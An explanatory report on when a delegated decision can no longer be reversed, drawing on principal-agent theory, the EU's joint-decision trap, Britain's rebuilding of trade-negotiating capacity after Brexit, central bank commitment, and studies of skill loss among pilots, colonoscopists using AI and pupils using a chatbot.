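# How to tell when a delegated decision can no longer be taken back

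## What it takes to undo a delegation

In delegation, a principal hands a decision to a delegate. The principal is the person or body to whom the decision originally belongs, and the delegate is the person, body or machine that makes it on the principal's behalf. Shareholders delegate to directors, patients to surgeons, states to international courts, and banks to software that accepts or refuses loan applications. Political scientists and economists usually call the delegate an "agent". *Delegation under anarchy*, a chapter by Hawkins, Lake and colleagues on states and international organisations, defines delegation as a "conditional grant of authority from a principal to an agent". Most principals assume they can end the arrangement, and they often have a formal right to do so. *Delegation to international courts and the limits of recontracting political power* (Alter, 2006) describes states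 as creating such courts through a "revocable delegation contract". But a principal may have a right to revoke in a contract or statute and still be unable to make the decisions itself immediately after using it.

### Revocation, resumption and switching

Consider a restaurant owner who used to decide every afternoon how much fish, meat and fruit to buy for the next day, from whom and at what price. Six years ago she gave the job to a buyer. She can end his authority tonight with a phone call. That call is revocation, the formal act of withdrawing the delegate's authority. The kitchen will still need food, but her old suppliers have closed or changed hands, she no longer knows what a crate of sea bass should cost in March, and only the buyer knows which deliveries tend to come up short. Suppose she needs three weeks before she can again keep every dish on the menu without throwing out more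 food than the restaurant used to. At that point she reaches resumption, which means that the principal is making the decisions again, to the required standard. The time from revocation to resumption, here three weeks, is the restoration time.

Her cold room holds food for two days, so two days is her tolerable interruption, the longest the principal can go without anyone making the decisions to the required standard. That is far shorter than three weeks, which puts her in a bad position, and she could not have learned this from the buyer's contract.

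She could also hire another buyer, or sign up for a wholesaler's automatic reordering service. This is switching, which replaces one delegate with another and leaves the decision delegated. Undoing a delegation means revocation followed by resumption, so switching alone does not count. People easily confuse the two because switching solves many of the usual problems, such as a buyer who is lazy or overpays. But the owner still cannot order food herself, which will hurt her if every buyer in town has the same weakness, or if they all realize that she cannot manage without a buyer.

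### The right to decide and control over the decision

For years before she thought of dismissing anyone, the owner had the right to change any order but signed whatever the buyer put in front of her. The standard terms for this come from Aghion and Tirole's *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), which distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. They argue that a principal with formal authority can always reverse a subordinate, but will refrain if the subordinate knows much more and wants roughly the same things.

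Their model is simple enough to set out. A principal and an agent choose among at least three possible projects that look identical at the start. One would be best for the principal, one would be best for the agent (it may be the same one), and some are bad enough that neither would dare to pick blindly. Each spends effort on finding out what the projects are worth. The principal succeeds with probability *E* and the agent with probability *e*. If the principal has found out, she takes her own favourite, whatever the agent recommends. If she has not and the agent has, she accepts his proposal, because a blind choice would probably be worse. His favourite brings her on average a fraction α of the profit *B* that her own favourite would have brought, and α measures how far their interests agree. Her expected payoff, before she subtracts the cost of her own effort, is

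*EB* + (1 − *E*)*e*α*B*.

The agent has real authority in the cases that the second term covers, which have probability (1 − *E*)*e*. Some invented numbers show how far control can shift while the principal keeps the right to decide. If *E* is 0.8 and *e* is 0.5, the principal decides in 80% of cases, the agent decides in 10%, and nothing happens in the remaining 10% because neither knows enough. If *E* falls to 0.1 and *e* rises to 0.9, the principal decides in 10% of cases and the agent in 81%.

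The principal investigates until the burden of a little more effort equals the expected gain, (1 − α*e*)*B*, so *E* falls as the agent becomes better informed (*e*) and as his aims come closer to hers (α). A principal with a diligent and trustworthy delegate therefore has the least reason to keep herself informed. The agent works harder the less she interferes, because his proposals are more likely to go through. The two adjustments reinforce each other until they settle. Anything that makes it harder for the principal to inform herself has the same effect, and Aghion and Tirole single out having too many subordinates to supervise. They also show that she will investigate less when the decision is urgent. They remark that company directors who wait for the annual report before getting involved usually have to approve it for lack of time.

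These arguments are theoretical and supported only by illustrations. Aghion and Tirole concede that systematic evidence on real authority is hard to find because real authority is hard to measure. Counting how often a principal overrules the agent would understate the principal's authority, since an agent who expects a refusal won't make the proposal. A restaurant owner who has not changed an order in four years may have an excellent buyer, or she may have no idea what she is signing.

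Two features of Aghion and Tirole's model limit what it can tell us about taking decisions back. First, they use "delegation" only for cases in which the agent receives the formal right to decide and the principal cannot overrule him. Ordinary usage is wider, since a board that approves everything its managers propose has in practice delegated too. Second, and more seriously, the effort the principal needs to inform herself in the basic model does not depend on how long she has left the matter to someone else, so she can always find out if she makes the effort. Aghion and Tirole do bring in time in a remark on fast-growing firms, but there the principal gets better at supervising with experience. The model does not include a principal who gets worse at supervising through lack of practice, which is the case where giving up control leads to losing the ability to exercise it.

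### The decisions already made

Suppose a bank lets an algorithm decide on mortgages and discovers after two years that it has been refusing sound applicants. The bank switches the algorithm off, and loan officers who have stayed in practice decide every application from the next day. This completely undoes the delegation, but not the harm to the applicants already refused. Even if the bank reopens their files, other people have bought some of the houses, and the applicants can't recover two years of rent.

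In *Reflections on the Reversibility of Nuclear Energy Technologies*, Bergen (2017) draws a similar distinction from the history of nuclear power in India, France and the United States. Bergen considers a technology reversible if people can stop its further development and deployment and can also undo its undesirable outcomes, whether material, institutional or symbolic. A country that closes its last reactor has met the first condition but not the second, because it still has the radioactive waste.

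An organisation may be able to repair the harm from delegated decisions without being able to take the decisions back, and the reverse is also possible. For example, a bank could compensate every applicant its algorithm wrongly refused but still keep using the algorithm because it dismissed its loan officers the year before. Although the dismissal was also a consequence of the delegation, it counts in judging whether the bank can take the decisions back because it affects the bank's ability to make them itself. Harm to the applicants should be assessed separately. An assessor who combines the two will tend to wrongly call a delegation irreversible because its results were terrible, or reversible because they were mild.

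### What counts as irreversible

People, including scientists, rarely say what they mean by "irreversible." Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues (2025), in *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes*, screened the full text of 996 articles and found 91 in which the idea played a substantial part. Even among those, 74.7% gave no explicit definition. The review covers natural science and excludes research on societies, so the figure can't be applied to writing on delegation, but it is a warning that the word may go undefined there too.

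*Revocability and reversibility in societal decision-making* (Verbruggen, 2013), a paper in ecological economics, gives the most useful definition of reversibility for this report: "the ability to maintain and to restore the functional performance of a system". Reversibility comes in degrees, from flexibility through rigidity to preclusion, with irreversibility as the absolute end of the scale. The degree depends on how long the impacts last, how much it costs to revoke the action, and whether something else can replace what was lost. Whether a replacement is possible depends on whether people value the thing itself or what it does. For example, an equally good loan a year later can replace the one an applicant was refused, but there is no substitute for a particular house the applicant wanted.

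This definition adds the idea of function. The restaurant owner restores what was lost once she orders well, even if she doesn't go back to her old suppliers and notebook. But on its own, the definition is too broad for delegation. A new buyer would also restore the function, since food would arrive, but the owner would be no closer to deciding for herself. A test for delegation also has to specify who performs the function.

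Ethicists who study harm to poor communities have proposed that how reversible a change is depends on the capacities, resources and values of those it affects. Without reference to a particular party, every change could be called irreversible because time does not run backwards, or hardly any could, because unlimited money, energy and patience would undo almost anything. If a plantation company fills in a swamp, anyone with excavators can dig it out again, but villagers who drew their water there and have no excavators cannot. Similarly, a ministry may be able to resume a delegated task that a small town hall can never take back, so a claim that a decision can be taken back is incomplete unless it specifies who can do so.

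Buhr and colleagues distinguish a categorical sense of irreversibility, for events such as extinction that nothing can reverse, from a relative sense that depends on a time scale people care about. They also reproduce two definitions from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research. In its fifth assessment report, the panel called a disturbed state irreversible if natural recovery takes substantially longer than the disturbance took to come about. In the sixth, recovery has to take substantially longer than "the time scale of interest". If we set aside the word "natural", the two definitions lead to opposite conclusions about the restaurant owner. She drifted into dependence over six years and needs three weeks to get out, so her position is easily reversible under the older definition. Under the newer one, with two days as the time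 scale of interest, it is irreversible. The newer definition is plainly the right one for her, because how long she took to become dependent doesn't matter to her customers.

Another definition in the same collection, by the climate scientist Tim Lenton, covers systems that do not recover when the original pressure returns to its old level and need a larger push in the other direction. This is called hysteresis, the persistence of an arrangement after the conditions that caused it have gone. For example, the owner may have hired her buyer because she had a newborn at home, but the buyer is still ordering now that the child is at school. Lenton adds that a change may be reversible in principle but not in practice, as is true of many contracts with a termination clause.

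Economists tend to treat irreversibility as a matter of price. An outlay is irreversible to the extent that the money can't be recovered, and whether anyone reverses a decision depends on what reversing it costs. Aghion and Tirole describe a variant they call contingent delegation, in which the agent may start a project without approval and the principal can stop it later at a cost. If stopping costs 50, the principal intervenes when having her own way would gain her 100, but lets the agent's choice stand when it would gain her only 20, even though she knows he chose wrongly. Their examples of regaining authority at a price are the impeachment of a president and the takeover of a badly run company. The price need not be a waste for society, since part of it may be a pay-off to departing managers, but the principal still has to pay it.

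### A working definition and two thresholds

A delegation is reversible for a given principal, at a given date, if the principal can resume making the decision to a stated standard, within the tolerable interruption and at a bearable cost. Each of these qualifications can change the answer, as a few variations on the restaurant example show. The figures are invented, and the cost is bearable in every row.

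| Case | Restoration time | Tolerable interruption | Reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The owner today, full menu, normal waste | 3 weeks | 2 days | No |
| The owner today, short menu from one wholesaler | 1 day | 2 days | Yes |
| The owner today, full menu, at the start of a four-week summer closure | 3 weeks | 4 weeks | Yes |
| The owner in the buyer's first month, full menu | 1 day | 2 days | Yes |
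| A restaurant group that owns the place and has staff who order for its other kitchens | 1 day | 2 days | Yes |

The second row deserves suspicion, because almost any delegation becomes reversible if the assessor lowers the standard far enough. The assessor therefore has to set the standard before anyone has seen the restoration time. There can be good reasons to accept a lower standard for a short while, and a short menu for three weeks may be a sensible plan, but it doesn't show that the owner can do what the buyer does.

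One of the two ways a delegation can stop being reversible is by crossing the capability threshold, the point after which restoration time exceeds the tolerable interruption, so the principal cannot undo the delegation safely. The owner can still revoke hers, but her cold room would then be empty for nineteen days. A principal can cross the threshold without any particular event marking it. The owner crossed it when her restoration time rose from two days to three, and she had no reason to notice.

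The cost threshold is the point after which undoing the delegation costs more than living with it, so a rational principal would not undo it. The reversal cost is everything the principal must spend or lose from now on to undo the delegation, excluding what she has already spent to set it up. Suppose an owner has delegated ordering to a buyer who overpays a friend's firm by £4,000 a year. Removing him would cost £12,000 in severance pay, spoiled food and lost custom, and the wages saved would equal the value of the extra hours she would have to work. Keeping him would cost £8,000 if she plans to retire in two years, so she should leave him in place, but £20,000 if she plans to stay for five, so she should take the ordering back. A fuller calculation would also count option value, the value of being able to choose later, when more is known. Beyond the cost threshold, the principal may also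 be in lock-in, a state in which earlier choices make leaving an arrangement costlier than staying, even if a better one exists.

In the working definition, "bearable" means on the right side of this second threshold. A principal who would find reversal worthwhile but cannot raise the money to pay for what resumption requires has a problem of capability instead, because her restoration time has no end.

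The two thresholds look alike from outside because the delegate stays in both cases, but bad news affects them differently. If the buyer begins to steal £20,000 a year, the owner is back on the right side of the cost threshold by the next morning, whatever her retirement plans, but her restoration time is still three weeks. A scandal can make a principal willing to take decisions back without making her able to, and a principal who counts on stepping in "if things get bad enough" has usually thought only about cost. Preparing before the phone call would help, because restoration time runs from revocation, so anything the owner relearns while the buyer is still at work comes off the three weeks.

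The first thing to assess is who may withdraw the delegation, because a principal without that power cannot begin. The second is whether the skill to make the decision survives, which largely determines the restoration time. The third is what has come to depend on the delegate, because these dependencies raise the reversal cost and can shorten the interruption people will tolerate. The last is what fallback the principal still has to use during the interruption.

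## Who has the power to withdraw the delegation

The restaurant owner could dismiss her buyer with a phone call because she owned the restaurant alone and had signed nothing to prevent it. Suppose instead that three sisters own it, and their partnership agreement requires all three to approve a dismissal. The buyer is married to the youngest sister, and his contract entitles him to six months' notice. Hiring him was just as easy, but he will probably keep the job for as long as the marriage lasts, because his wife can block his dismissal.

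### The questions in order

An assessor should begin by asking who may revoke the delegation. If the principal is a group, a member may be free to withdraw alone, or it may have to persuade the group to end the delegation for everyone, which is much harder. Some principals can take back only a whole bundle of decisions, not the single one they want. Even the principal's own lawyers may not know who has the power to revoke. After Britain voted to leave the European Union in June 2016, ministers believed they could give notice of withdrawal on their own authority, but the Supreme Court ruled in January 2017 that they needed an Act of Parliament.

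A group also needs a majority to end the delegation, but often needs no vote to continue it. If a company can appoint a manager by simple majority but needs three quarters of the votes to remove him, shareholders with just over a quarter can keep him in the job indefinitely.

A long notice period hurts a principal whose delegate is doing damage, because the delegate stays in charge during it, but it helps a principal who has forgotten how to do the job and needs time to relearn it. The assessor should find out who can shorten or extend the period, because the principal often can't do so alone.

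Finally, the delegate or those who gain from the delegation may be able to veto its withdrawal, as the youngest sister can. The European Commission, the EU's executive, often can too. The EU can pass most laws only if the Commission proposes them, so governments that have given the Commission a power by legislation usually can't repeal that legislation until it proposes the repeal. A delegate with no formal veto may still influence its own dismissal, for instance because the principal relies on its advice.

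### Why authority is harder to recover than to grant

Sometimes the rule for taking a decision back is stricter than the rule for delegating it. A national parliament may approve a treaty by simple majority but then need the agreement of every other signatory to change any part of it. *The Joint-Decision Trap* (Scharpf, 1988) explains how recovery can be harder even when the voting rule stays the same. To understand why the European Community, the EU's forerunner, frustrated its members without falling apart, Scharpf compared it with West Germany, where the federal government and the states had since 1969 jointly planned and paid for university building, regional industrial policy and farm modernisation. In both systems the member governments took part directly in central decisions and had to agree unanimously, or nearly so.

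Scharpf, following the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, argues that the effect of a unanimity rule depends on the "default condition", meaning what happens if the members fail to agree. Before they set up a common policy, each member remains free to act alone if they fail to agree, so nobody has to join a scheme that makes them worse off. Once the policy exists and nobody can leave, it stays in place unless they all agree to change it. A single government that likes the policy can then keep it going against the wishes of all the others, even if it no longer serves its original purpose.

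His main European example is the Common Agricultural Policy, which kept food prices high to support farmers' incomes. West Germany accepted it in exchange for a common market in industrial goods, and insisted on high prices to protect its own farmers. Like everyone else, the Germans underestimated how much surplus food those prices would produce, and by the time they found out, they needed unanimous agreement to change the system. Consumers paid through higher food prices and through the taxes used to buy and store the surplus. Britain and West Germany, which paid in more than they got back, made some progress in 1984 because the Community was running out of money and needed unanimous consent to raise more. For once, failure to agree would have hurt the policy's supporters. Even so, the result was a fairly permissive quota on milk.

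When every government has a veto, repeal quickly becomes less likely as members are added. As an invented example, each government might have a one in ten chance of wanting to keep a given policy, independently of the others. With twelve members, as the Community had in 1988, the chance that nobody blocks repeal would be 0.9¹², or about 28%. With 27 members it would be about 6%. A simple majority for repeal would be almost certain in both cases. These odds are not realistic estimates, because real governments' interests are not independent and the others can buy off an objector.

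Members do sometimes escape the joint decision trap. Scharpf thought they could if they worked on common problems instead of haggling over their own shares, although he found that haggling had prevailed in both systems. His *No exit from the joint decision trap* describes how a high-powered German commission set up in 2003 failed to agree on constitutional reform. But in 2006 a coalition of the two largest parties passed a reform that, among other things, ended the joint task of university building, 37 years after it began.

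Rules like these also strengthen the delegate. Pollack (1997), in *Delegation, agency, and agenda setting in the European Community*, asked whether the member governments still controlled the Commission and the Court of Justice. Part of his answer was that if the governments can cut the Commission's powers only by unanimity, the Commission needs to keep just one of them content to prevent this. Pollack likened treaty revision to a nuclear option, sure to work but so hard to use that the threat of it does little to keep the institutions in line. The threat is more believable when a majority can change the rules by ordinary legislation.

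### How Britain took back its trade policy

When Britain joined the European Communities on 1 January 1973, it gave up the right to set its own tariffs and make its own trade agreements. British ministers had a say in the common position, but the Commission negotiated the agreements. Answering a parliamentary question as a minister, Soubry (2016, *Trade Agreements*) said her department's role was to lead the government's effort to influence the EU's position.

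Britain could leave the European Union altogether, but it could not take back trade policy and keep the rest of its membership, because members of a customs union charge the same tariffs on goods from outside. Since 2009, Article 50 of the Treaty on European Union has let any member withdraw without the consent of the others, which is a very clear right to revoke by the standards of international organisations. Membership ends at most two years after notice, with or without agreed terms, unless all the governments agree to an extension.

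Britain gave notice on 29 March 2017 that it would leave the EU. After several extensions, it left on 31 January 2020, but EU trade rules still applied to it during a transition period that ended on 31 December 2020. Britain then ran its own trade policy for the first time in 48 years, according to *Progress with trade negotiations* (2021), a report by the National Audit Office, which audits government spending for Parliament.

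Britain may have had no trade negotiators at the start of the Brexit process. Oliver Letwin, who had run the government's first Brexit unit, said soon after the referendum that it had none, as Civil Service World reported in *Former Brexit minister Oliver Letwin*. Official figures cover trade policy staff, a wider group. *EU Staff* (Swire, 2016), an answer from a Foreign Office minister, put their number at over 40 across government. *DIT is attracting top talent to trade team* (Department for International Trade, 2017) gave 45 for June 2016. One of the department's officials told MPs that these staff had worked in a support role, according to Civil Service World's *Brexit*.

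The National Audit Office's *Implementing the UK's exit from the European Union* (2018) gives a much higher figure for the same month, probably because the two bodies were counting different people. A ministerial answer republished on the website Parallel Parliament mentions around 100 export control staff separately from the trade policy core, and some of them could account for the gap. The later figures in the table come from the department and the National Audit Office, including its *Preparing for trade negotiations* (2019).

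| Date | Staff | Whom the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| June 2016 | 45 | Trade policy team (Department for International Trade) |
| June 2016 | 119 | Trade Policy Group (National Audit Office) |
| August 2017 | Over 300 | Trade policy team (Department for International Trade) |
| October 2017 | 495 | Trade Policy Group (National Audit Office) |
| February 2019 | About 650 | Trade Policy Group, including contractors and staff on loan (National Audit Office) |
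| September 2021 | 521 | Full-time equivalents working directly on negotiating and implementing agreements (National Audit Office) |

The last row uses a narrower definition, so it doesn't show a decline.

According to its own account in Civil Service Quarterly's *Establishing the Department for International Trade* (2016), the department recruited its first staff almost entirely from elsewhere in the civil service and more than doubled the team within three months. It then hired people from abroad with expertise Britain lacked. A chief negotiator came from New Zealand, and an expert on rules of origin, which determine the country a product counts as coming from, came from Australia. The department also set up training with the Foreign Office, and by March 2019 this training had offered more than 1,000 places at its two lower levels.

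Experienced staff were harder to find than staff in general. The National Audit Office explained in 2018 that trade negotiating skills were scarce, that departments were competing for the same people, and that the civil service's habit of moving officials every few years was a poor way to produce specialists. In May 2019, the department had about 650 people in post and thought it was still 135 short. The National Audit Office expected the department to rely on "relatively inexperienced staff" against highly experienced opponents.

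The most urgent job was to replace the trade agreements with other countries that Britain had as an EU member. The department aimed to finish by 29 March 2019, the original leaving date, but some weeks later it had signed only ten out of 34. If Britain had left on time and without a transition, it would have lost the benefit of most of the others. Instead it got another 21 months, and by the end of 2020 it had secured 33 agreements from a list that had grown to 39, covering 98.6% of the trade at stake.

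To leave the EU, Britain legally needed only a short Act of Parliament, a letter and a two-year wait. Getting ready took about four and a half years from the referendum, and the Commission kept running trade policy throughout. If we date revocation from the end of 2020, when the EU's authority over British trade ended, and the standard is keeping the old agreements going, Britain's restoration time was close to zero. It would probably have been years if preparation had started only then. Britain could decide to leave by itself, but it needed the other EU governments' agreement to have enough time to prepare.

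That standard is also modest. The department had little time, so it copied existing terms where it could. It finished a deal with Japan within five months, compared with an estimated average of 28 for trade negotiations, but it worked from the EU's text. It had wanted to include protections for investors, but dropped them because it lacked time to agree the details with other departments. By a higher standard, such as making new agreements in support of a settled national strategy, resumption came later. Britain reached agreements in principle with Australia and New Zealand during 2021, but at the end of that year the National Audit Office found that the department still had not set out its trade strategy in one place.

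Aghion and Tirole's distinction between formal and real authority applies to the power over tariffs that Britain regained. Britain used that power in 2024 when it declined to copy the EU's tariffs on Chinese electric cars. But The Irish Times' *EU urges UK to raise tariffs on Chinese cars* (2026) reported that the EU has since told Britain to raise its own tariffs on them and align more closely if it wants to avoid "made in Europe" rules that would hurt its exports. Britain had already reluctantly followed the EU in doubling steel tariffs to 50%. Prime Minister Andy Burnham has also named a customs union as one of four long-term options, and Mondaq's *UK–EU Relations* points out that this would again limit Britain's freedom to set tariffs. This pressure is weak evidence of the effects of delegation, though, because the EU accounts for about half of Britain's trade and would put much the same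 pressure on a Britain that had never joined.

### Delegations made hard to revoke on purpose

Some principals want a veto or a long notice period, even though it makes the delegation harder to withdraw. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott gave the classic reason in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). Suppose a government doesn't want people to build houses on a flood plain, and announces that it will never pay for flood defences there. Once the houses are up, paying for defences is the sensible thing to do. People foresee this, so they build. The government would have done better if it had been unable to change its mind.

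The same thing can happen with inflation. Employers and unions agree wages based on the inflation they expect. A government can then raise output for a while by letting prices rise faster than expected, which makes labour cheaper in real terms. But employers and unions know the government will be tempted to do this, so they build higher inflation into wages from the start, and the country gets the inflation without the extra output.

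A simplified model of a kind common in textbooks shows what it is worth to tie the government's hands. Let π be inflation, πᵉ the inflation people expected and *u* a random shock to the economy. Output, measured from its normal level, is *x* = π − πᵉ + *u*. The government would like output to be *k* above normal and gives output a weight of λ relative to inflation, so it tries to minimise

π² + λ(*x* − *k*)².

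It chooses π after seeing the shock. Taking expectations as given, its best choice is π = λ(πᵉ + *k* − *u*)/(1 + λ). People can work this out too, and expectations match average inflation only when both equal λ*k*. Average output is then just normal. A law that fixed inflation at zero would save the country λ*k* of pointless inflation, but would stop the government from cushioning shocks. If the shocks have variance σ², comparing the average losses shows that the law is better when

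(1 + λ)*k*² > σ².

In other words, it pays to bind yourself when the temptation is strong and surprises are mild.

Kenneth Rogoff found in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target* (1985) that, rather than choose either extreme, the government should hand the decision to an independent central banker who cares more about inflation than society does but still cares about output. The table gives society's average loss in the simplified model for λ = 1 and *k* = 1, with a banker whose λ is 0.5.

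| Who sets inflation | Typical shock (σ) of 1 point | Typical shock (σ) of 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| The government, freely | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| A law fixing it at zero | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| Rogoff's central banker | 1.8 | 3.5 |

Delegating monetary policy to a central banker doesn't work if the government can overrule the banker whenever they disagree. Bennett McCallum argued in *Two Fallacies Concerning Central-Bank Independence* (1995) that delegation merely moves the problem, because a government that is tempted to inflate is also tempted to undo the delegation. Delegation is therefore worthwhile only to the extent that it is hard to revoke.

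Some evidence suggests that independence helps. Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers, in *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (1993), found that industrial countries with more independent central banks had lower average inflation and no clear loss in growth or employment. But this is a correlation, and a country whose voters hate inflation might well choose both an independent bank and low inflation.

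Some delegations are much harder to withdraw than others. Parliament gave the Bank of England its independence over interest rates in a 1998 Act and could repeal it by simple majority. The Act also lets the Treasury give the Bank orders in extreme economic circumstances, but such an order lapses after 28 days unless both Houses approve it, and after three months in any case. The EU treaties establish the European Central Bank's independence, so every member state would have to ratify an amendment to change it. Joining the euro is even harder to reverse. The treaties provide for fixing a country's conversion rate "irrevocably" when it joins, and the only exit procedure they contain, Article 50, takes the country out of the whole Union.

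The main objection to all such commitments is that they still bind when circumstances change. In the model, a law that made sense when typical shocks were 1 point does harm once they reach 2, and by then nobody can repeal it. Greece was in roughly this position after 2009. It could not devalue its currency or set its own interest rates, and unemployment passed 27% in 2013. In 2015 its government accepted terms it had campaigned against rather than leave the euro.

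Defenders of the euro reply that an exit procedure would have made things worse, since depositors would move their money out of any country that looked likely to use it. That is a serious argument, but without one, the designers had to be right about conditions decades ahead, which is hard to do.

A real change of circumstances is hard to tell from the temptation that the commitment was meant to resist. A government facing a recession and an election will sincerely believe that this time is exceptional. Britain deals with this by writing the exception down beforehand and requiring someone other than the tempted minister to approve it. This works only for emergencies that people can describe in advance.

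Kydland and Prescott's argument applies only when the principal expects to be tempted to go back on a decision and other people act on what they expect the principal to do. Most principals delegate to save time or to get expertise. The restaurant owner gains nothing by making her buyer impossible to dismiss, and if he proposes a ten-year contract for the sake of stability, she should ask whether it protects her or only protects him from dismissal.

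### What a right to revoke leaves out

This test is the easiest to carry out because the answers are mostly in documents, but it isn't enough on its own. A veto or a demanding majority is a real obstacle, although it isn't always final: a state can break a treaty if it is willing to accept the consequences. A clear right to revoke is easier to misread, because a principal who has it may still be unable to make the decisions afterwards.

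On the day of the referendum, Britain could take back control of its trade policy by leaving the EU, which required two years' notice but no one else's consent. Its legal position had improved in 2009, when Article 50 gave the EU treaties their first exit clause, but by then Britain had gone 36 years without negotiating a trade agreement of its own.

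## Whether the skill to decide survives

A principal that can take back a decision still needs people who can make it. Britain could hire its chief trade negotiator from New Zealand because New Zealand had never stopped negotiating. Britain would have been better off if its own staff had only been out of practice, and much worse off if nobody anywhere had kept the skill.

### Four ways to lose a skill

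People get worse at making decisions when they stop practising. The restaurant owner has lost track of prices, but she would relearn them after a few weeks of ordering. An organisation can also lose the people who had the skill. A bank that dismissed its loan officers has nobody to retrain, so it must hire, and it can do that only while other banks still employ loan officers.

The skill can also be lost more slowly, as the junior work that trained successors disappears. The owner's kitchen assistants used to learn ordering by going to market with her and carrying the crates, but now the buyer goes alone. Everyone in the kitchen does their present job just as well, so the owner will notice the loss only when she wants someone to take over, and then she will have to wait as long as an apprenticeship takes.

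A principal can also lose knowledge that nobody wrote down, often because nobody knew it mattered. If the last person who had it has died or forgotten it, the principal has to rediscover it by trial and error and can't predict how long that will take.

An assessor has to find out whether the staff who could make the decision have left or are only out of practice, because the remedies differ. Refresher courses can't help if no staff remain, and recruitment is unnecessarily slow and expensive if the existing staff only need two weeks' practice.

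### What experienced people forget

Airline pilots have let computers do much of their flying for decades. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Stephen Casner and colleagues put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and varied how much automation they could use. Most could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand, even if they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that goes with hand-flying, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next navigational step and recognising that an instrument had failed. Casner and colleagues suggest these thinking skills last better in pilots who actively follow what the automation is doing. The sample is small, and nobody had tested the same pilots before they got used to automation.

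In *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (1998), Winfred Arthur and colleagues pooled 53 earlier articles and found a similar pattern. People lost more of their ability at mental tasks than at physical ones, and after more than a year without practice their average performance had fallen by 1.4 standard deviations. This makes a decision harder to take back, since deciding is nearly all thinking. A pilot who lands smoothly by hand has shown only physical skill, which is the part of the job most likely to survive.

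The most direct evidence on experts who work with AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres that introduced such a system at the end of 2021. Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 27.6 years of experience. The centres used the system on some days and not on others, so the doctors still did some colonoscopies without it. In the three months before AI was introduced, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without AI, a fall of 6.0 percentage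 points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

Other things changed besides the use of AI. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres could take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), thinks the extra workload could explain the decline. The patients were different too, although Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, and the larger share of men should have pushed detection up. They also concede that the biggest falls came at the two centres that had started highest, which is what one would expect if those centres' initial detection rates had been high by chance.

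Another reason for doubt is that the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients with the AI switched on, a lower rate than they had achieved without AI a few months earlier. Randomised trials had found that AI raises detection by about 8 percentage points. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the trials overstated AI's benefit because the doctors used for comparison had already lost skill from using it. That may be right, but a heavier workload would also have lowered detection both with and without AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning published in October 2026, found no other direct evidence of clinicians losing skill and treats this finding as an early signal.

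Even if AI did cause the fall, the doctors may not have forgotten anything. Three months is a short time to lose a skill built over decades. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who are used to AI become less motivated and less focused without it. A doctor who has stopped looking carefully can start again as soon as she knows she is working without AI, but she would need retraining if she could no longer recognise a flat adenoma.

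### How fast a skill comes back

Whether a principal can take a decision back depends more on how long people need to relearn the skill than on how much of it they have forgotten. Suppose a payroll clerk has lost half her speed but would regain it in a week, while a tax specialist has lost only a tenth of his accuracy but would need six months to catch up with changes in the law. An employer that can tolerate a month's interruption can take back payroll but not tax.

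Researchers have studied relearning much less than forgetting, but some of the results on relearning are encouraging. In *Factors in the Retention and Relearning of Perceptual-Motor Skill* (1962), Edwin Fleishman and James Parker trained people on a difficult task that resembled steering an aircraft by radar, then left them without practice for up to two years. The trainees lost very little of their skill and recovered it within minutes. However, the task relied on hand-eye coordination, and skills of that kind last best.

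In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing whether doctors' skill recovers after they stop using AI. They followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after they stopped. The table shows how often the doctors found a polyp at least 5 mm across, which is a simpler measure than the Polish one because it needs no laboratory test.

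| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group changed significantly between the first phase and the last. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, and suggest that deskilling may wear off once the AI is gone.

That would be good news, but their trial can't confirm it. They didn't measure how the doctors performed without AI during the months when they were using it, so there may have been no loss to recover from. The AI made no significant difference to the experienced doctors' results, so they may have paid it too little attention to come to depend on it. The inexperienced doctors were still learning, which could have hidden a loss. Even for the experienced group, the confidence interval is compatible with a fall from 28%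 to about 23%. Pedersen and colleagues mention a study by Okumura and colleagues in which unaided detection didn't decline over three years of AI use, although the doctors may have been improving for other reasons during that time.

These studies make it likely that experienced doctors can stop using this kind of AI after several months without lasting harm. They are a poor guide to a hospital that has used it for fifteen years, where many doctors would never have worked without it.

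### People who never acquire the skill

Only people who have learned a skill can relearn it, and several experiments have tested what happens to learners who can delegate. In *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues report a randomised trial with nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a mathematics topic, the pupils practised, and then they sat an exam without help. During practice, some classes had only their books, some had a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4 that worked much like ChatGPT, and some had a tutoring version. The tutor's prompt included the correct solutions, common mistakes, and an instruction to give hints without revealing the answer.

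Pupils with the ordinary chatbot did 48% better than the control group in practice but 17% worse in the exam, where they scored 5.4 points below the control average of 32 out of 100. Pupils with the tutor did 127% better in practice and about the same as the control group in the exam. The most common message to the ordinary chatbot was a request for the answer. When Bastani and colleagues sent it the same request, it was right only 51% of the time, but they found that its mistakes explained less of the harm than the pupils' habit of relying on it.

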